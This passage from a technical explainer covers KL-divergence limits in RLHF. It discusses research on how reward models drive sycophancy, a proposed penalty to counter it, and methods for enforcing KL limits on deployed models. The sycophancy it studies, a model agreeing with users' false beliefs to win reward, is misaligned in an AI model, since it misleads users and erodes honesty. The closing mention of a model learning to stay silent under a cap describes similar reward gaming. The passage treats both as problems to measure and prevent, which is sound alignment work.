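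A developer can constrain a known problem behaviour directly. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study the tendency of models to agree with a user's false beliefs. The best policy at a given β agrees more often than the reference model exactly when, among the reference model's responses, those that agree have a higher average exp(r/β) than those that don't. They tested public reward models on questions where the user suggests a wrong answer. On about 30 to 40% of the questions, agreeing responses scored higher on average than corrections. Best-of-n sampling made the model more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the others.

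A KL limit is a poor way to stop a model from agreeing with false beliefs, because such agreement is not rare in the reference model. Suppose the reference model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time and agreement earns one extra unit of reward. At the β of 0.224 from the normal example, the policy agrees 96% of the time, yet its KL divergence from the reference is only 1.4 nats, far below a limit of 10 nats. To guarantee through KL alone that agreement stays below 25%, the developer would need a limit of 0.007 nats, which would prevent almost any learning.

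Shapira and colleagues instead require that the policy agree no more often than the reference model. Among the policies that satisfy this, they find the one closest to the ordinary optimum. It results from subtracting a penalty from the reward of every agreeing response:

penalty = max(0, β log(m₁/m₀))

Here m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's agreeing responses, and m₀ is the average over its corrections. In the example, the penalty is exactly one unit, which cancels the unfair advantage and returns agreement to 20%. The policy can still improve in other ways.

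Shapira and colleagues also derive a version with one penalty for all prompts, which is a Lagrange multiplier on the average rate of agreement. Dual ascent could find this multiplier during training, with the same risk of overshoot as for any other multiplier. Both versions need an agreement detector that stays reliable while the policy trains against it. They have not tested their correction in training, though they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

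Developers can also test for a known behaviour directly. If 3,000 responses contain no example of it, its frequency on prompts like those tested is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. No practical KL limit guarantees this, but a KL limit does apply, however loosely, to behaviours nobody has thought to test for.

### Enforcing a limit on the final model

A controller steers KL toward a target during training, but developers usually care about the model that users will receive. They can enforce a KL limit on that model in several ways, which offer different guarantees.

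| Method | What it guarantees | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Training ends near the limit on training prompts | Lost training |
| Held-out checkpoint test | Mean KL within the limit on similar prompts, with a chosen confidence | Saved checkpoints and extra sampling |
| Mixing log-probabilities | Nothing until the developer measures the mixture | Up to twice the time and memory |
| Choosing a model at random | KL at most a chosen fraction of the tuned model's | Many responses come from the reference model |
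| Cap during generation | KL within the budget in every conversation | The reference model must run at every token |

Early stopping is the simplest way to enforce a KL limit. It should lose little compared with a KL penalty if the two give the same gold score at each KL, as *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found. That study also found that, without a penalty, KL grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps. If KL reaches 10 nats at step 100, it will be about 12.1 at step 110, so a developer who checks every ten steps can easily exceed the limit by 2 nats. Keeping the previous checkpoint avoids most of this excess.

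A held-out test is stricter. The developer samples fresh responses to prompts that training did not use and rejects any checkpoint whose KL is too high, much as TRPO's line search rejects an update. In the normal example, 1,024 responses give a standard error of 0.14 nats, so a reading below 9.77 gives about 95% confidence that the true mean is under 10. This assumes an unbiased estimator, and the error grows if the KL varies between prompts. A developer who tests twenty checkpoints and picks one that passes should test it again on new prompts, because it may have passed by luck.

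A test on sampled prompts can still miss rare prompts with a very high KL. If one prompt in 10,000 has a KL of 10,000 nats, these prompts add 1 nat to the mean, but a sample of 1,024 prompts has a 90% chance of containing none of them.

If every checkpoint exceeds the limit, mixing the tuned model with the reference model can bring it back within the limit. In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) combine the two models' log-probabilities, with a weight of λ on the tuned model and 1 − λ on the reference model. When applied to whole responses, this turns the best policy for β into the best policy for β/λ. In the normal example, the KL is proportional to λ², so a policy at 22.1 nats needs a λ of 0.67 to reach 10 nats. Its average reward falls from 6.65 to 4.47, which is the highest attainable at that KL.

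Mixing token by token, as generation requires, only approximates this result, so the developer has to measure the mixture's KL and adjust λ until it meets the limit. Mixing during generation also roughly doubles the time and memory needed. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by training a single model to imitate the mixture. Their tuned model answered mathematics problems with 34% fewer tokens than its reference model, and an imitation of the mixture at λ = 0.5 used 17% fewer. The imitation is a new model, so the developer has to measure its KL too. Averaging the two models' weights also produces a single model, but there is no formula for its KL.

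Choosing between the two models at random for each response gives a firmer guarantee. If the tuned model answers a share w of the prompts, the KL is at most w times the tuned model's KL, because KL is convex. Setting w to 0.45 therefore brings a KL of 22.1 nats below 10, whatever the two models are like. But the average reward drops to 3.0, and any bad behaviour that the tuned model always shows will still appear in at least 45% of responses.

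A cap during generation, like the one in Cohen and colleagues' experiment, is the only method in the table that keeps each conversation within a fixed KL budget, even on prompts unlike those in training. It works because the system compares the two models at every token. The probability bounds for 10 or 20 nats still apply, though, and they were loose enough for the teacher to learn to stay silent.
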